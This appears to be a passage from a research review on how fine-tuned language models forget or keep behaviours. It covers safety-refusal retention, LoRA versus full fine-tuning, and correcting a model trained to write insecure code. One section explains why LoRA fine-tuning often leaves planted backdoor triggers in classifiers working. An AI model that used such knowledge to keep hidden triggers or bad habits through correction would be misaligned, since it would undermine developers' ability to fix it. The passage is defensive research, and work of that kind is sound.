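| Examples added | Random choice | Refusals, evenly drawn | Refusals, by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.44 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
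| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Adding 100 examples chosen by similarity reduced the score from 2.37 to 1.39, or by 41%, while adding 100 chosen at random reduced it by 22%. The first result matches the abstract's reduction of up to 41%, which the abstract attributes to 0.05% additional data. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, so the abstract's 0.05% appears to be ten times too small.

The 41% figure is also the best result at that size and comes from a single run. With 150 examples, the same method did slightly worse than with 100. Drawing refusals evenly gave a steadier advantage, with a reduction of 33% at 100 examples. By 500 examples, the selection method hardly mattered, and random selection alone reduced the score by 73%. Models trained on more safety data more often refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

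Llama 2 7B appears to be the base version, which has no safety training to forget. The main experiment may therefore measure how quickly a model learns to refuse rather than how well it retains refusal. A smaller test on the safety-trained Llama 3 Instruct is more relevant to retention. With 100 examples, the model scored 0.83 when they were chosen at random and 0.70 when they were chosen by the even selection.

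### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Dan Biderman and colleagues' 2024 paper *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* states a common view in its title. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports both claims. When the language model BERT learned several tasks in turn, it lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and only 0.6 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA had evidently learned less to begin with.

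Other comparisons disagree, partly because they used different learning rates. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the earlier result on GPT-2 when each method used the learning rate at which it learned best. At lower rates, full fine-tuning could learn more and forget less than LoRA if it used the same optimiser as pretraining. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more, but they gave both methods the same very low rate. O'Neill and colleagues gave LoRA a rate nearly seven times that of full fine-tuning so that the two methods would learn a new fact roughly equally well.

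The task may also affect forgetting. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), the two methods caused about the same amount of forgetting, possibly because the models could already translate well and had to change little. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

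Where LoRA does forget less, it could also be worse at removing an error. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, studied text classifiers with planted triggers. Fine-tuning on clean data with LoRA often leaves such triggers working, while full fine-tuning partly overwrites them. The usual explanation is LoRA's low rank, but Luong and Chen argue that the updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions. For a simplified classifier with weights W + s·ΔW, they prove that the correct label wins on a triggered input if

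s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest factors by which the original weights and the LoRA update can stretch an input. The quantity ρ_bd measures the strength of the trigger, and ρ_eff measures how much the update favours the correct label even when the trigger is present. If the two ρ values are equal and the original weights are 20 times as strong as the update, s must exceed 20. O'Neill and colleagues' settings correspond to an s of 2.

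LoRA should correct errors better when the new training examples answer the same prompts as the incorrect ones than when they are clean text without the trigger. For example, Rao and colleagues re-aligned their financial-advice models with LoRA, even at rank 1.

If the model learned the error in a LoRA run and the developer has kept the added matrices separate from the original weights, deleting those matrices restores the original model exactly. It also removes anything useful the model learned in that run.

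### Removing an error while keeping everything else

No experiment has yet combined these methods to remove one learned error while checking that the model keeps its other abilities. The implications for the insecure-code model are therefore inferences.

The correction would use secure answers to coding requests, because those directly contradict the habit. The answers should vary in wording, programming language and type of security hole. O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest that this variety would help preserve unrelated knowledge, and Pham and colleagues' results suggest that broad coverage matters most when examples are scarce. If the model already gives secure answers fairly often, the developer could sample the model's answers during training and keep those that pass a security check. If it almost never does, the secure answers would have to come from another source, which could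 harm other abilities.

Replay would protect those other abilities, but the developer would need to keep the error out of the replay data. Pretraining text, or samples from a copy saved before the bad fine-tuning, would be better than samples from the corrupted model. A developer who has only the corrupted model could leave coding requests out of the replay data, although replay would still preserve errors on other subjects.

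A developer choosing training settings needs to measure the error separately from the abilities the model should keep. Joshi and colleagues' method rewards retention of everything in its test suite, so if the suite included the habit of writing insecure code, keeping that habit would count as success. The developer would instead look for a low rate of insecure code and high scores on everything else. Monitoring the training run can't replace these tests, because neither the training loss nor the distance the weights moved indicated severe forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. The test suite need not be large, since on their tasks three benchmarks (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine.

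Even with better data, the choice of learning rate may involve a tradeoff. A low rate spares other abilities but, judging by Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments, may leave the model quick to relearn insecure coding. To test this, researchers could correct copies of one insecure-code model at different learning rates, with and without replay, until all the copies wrote insecure code equally rarely. They could then train every copy on the same few insecure examples and compare how quickly each went back to writing insecure code.
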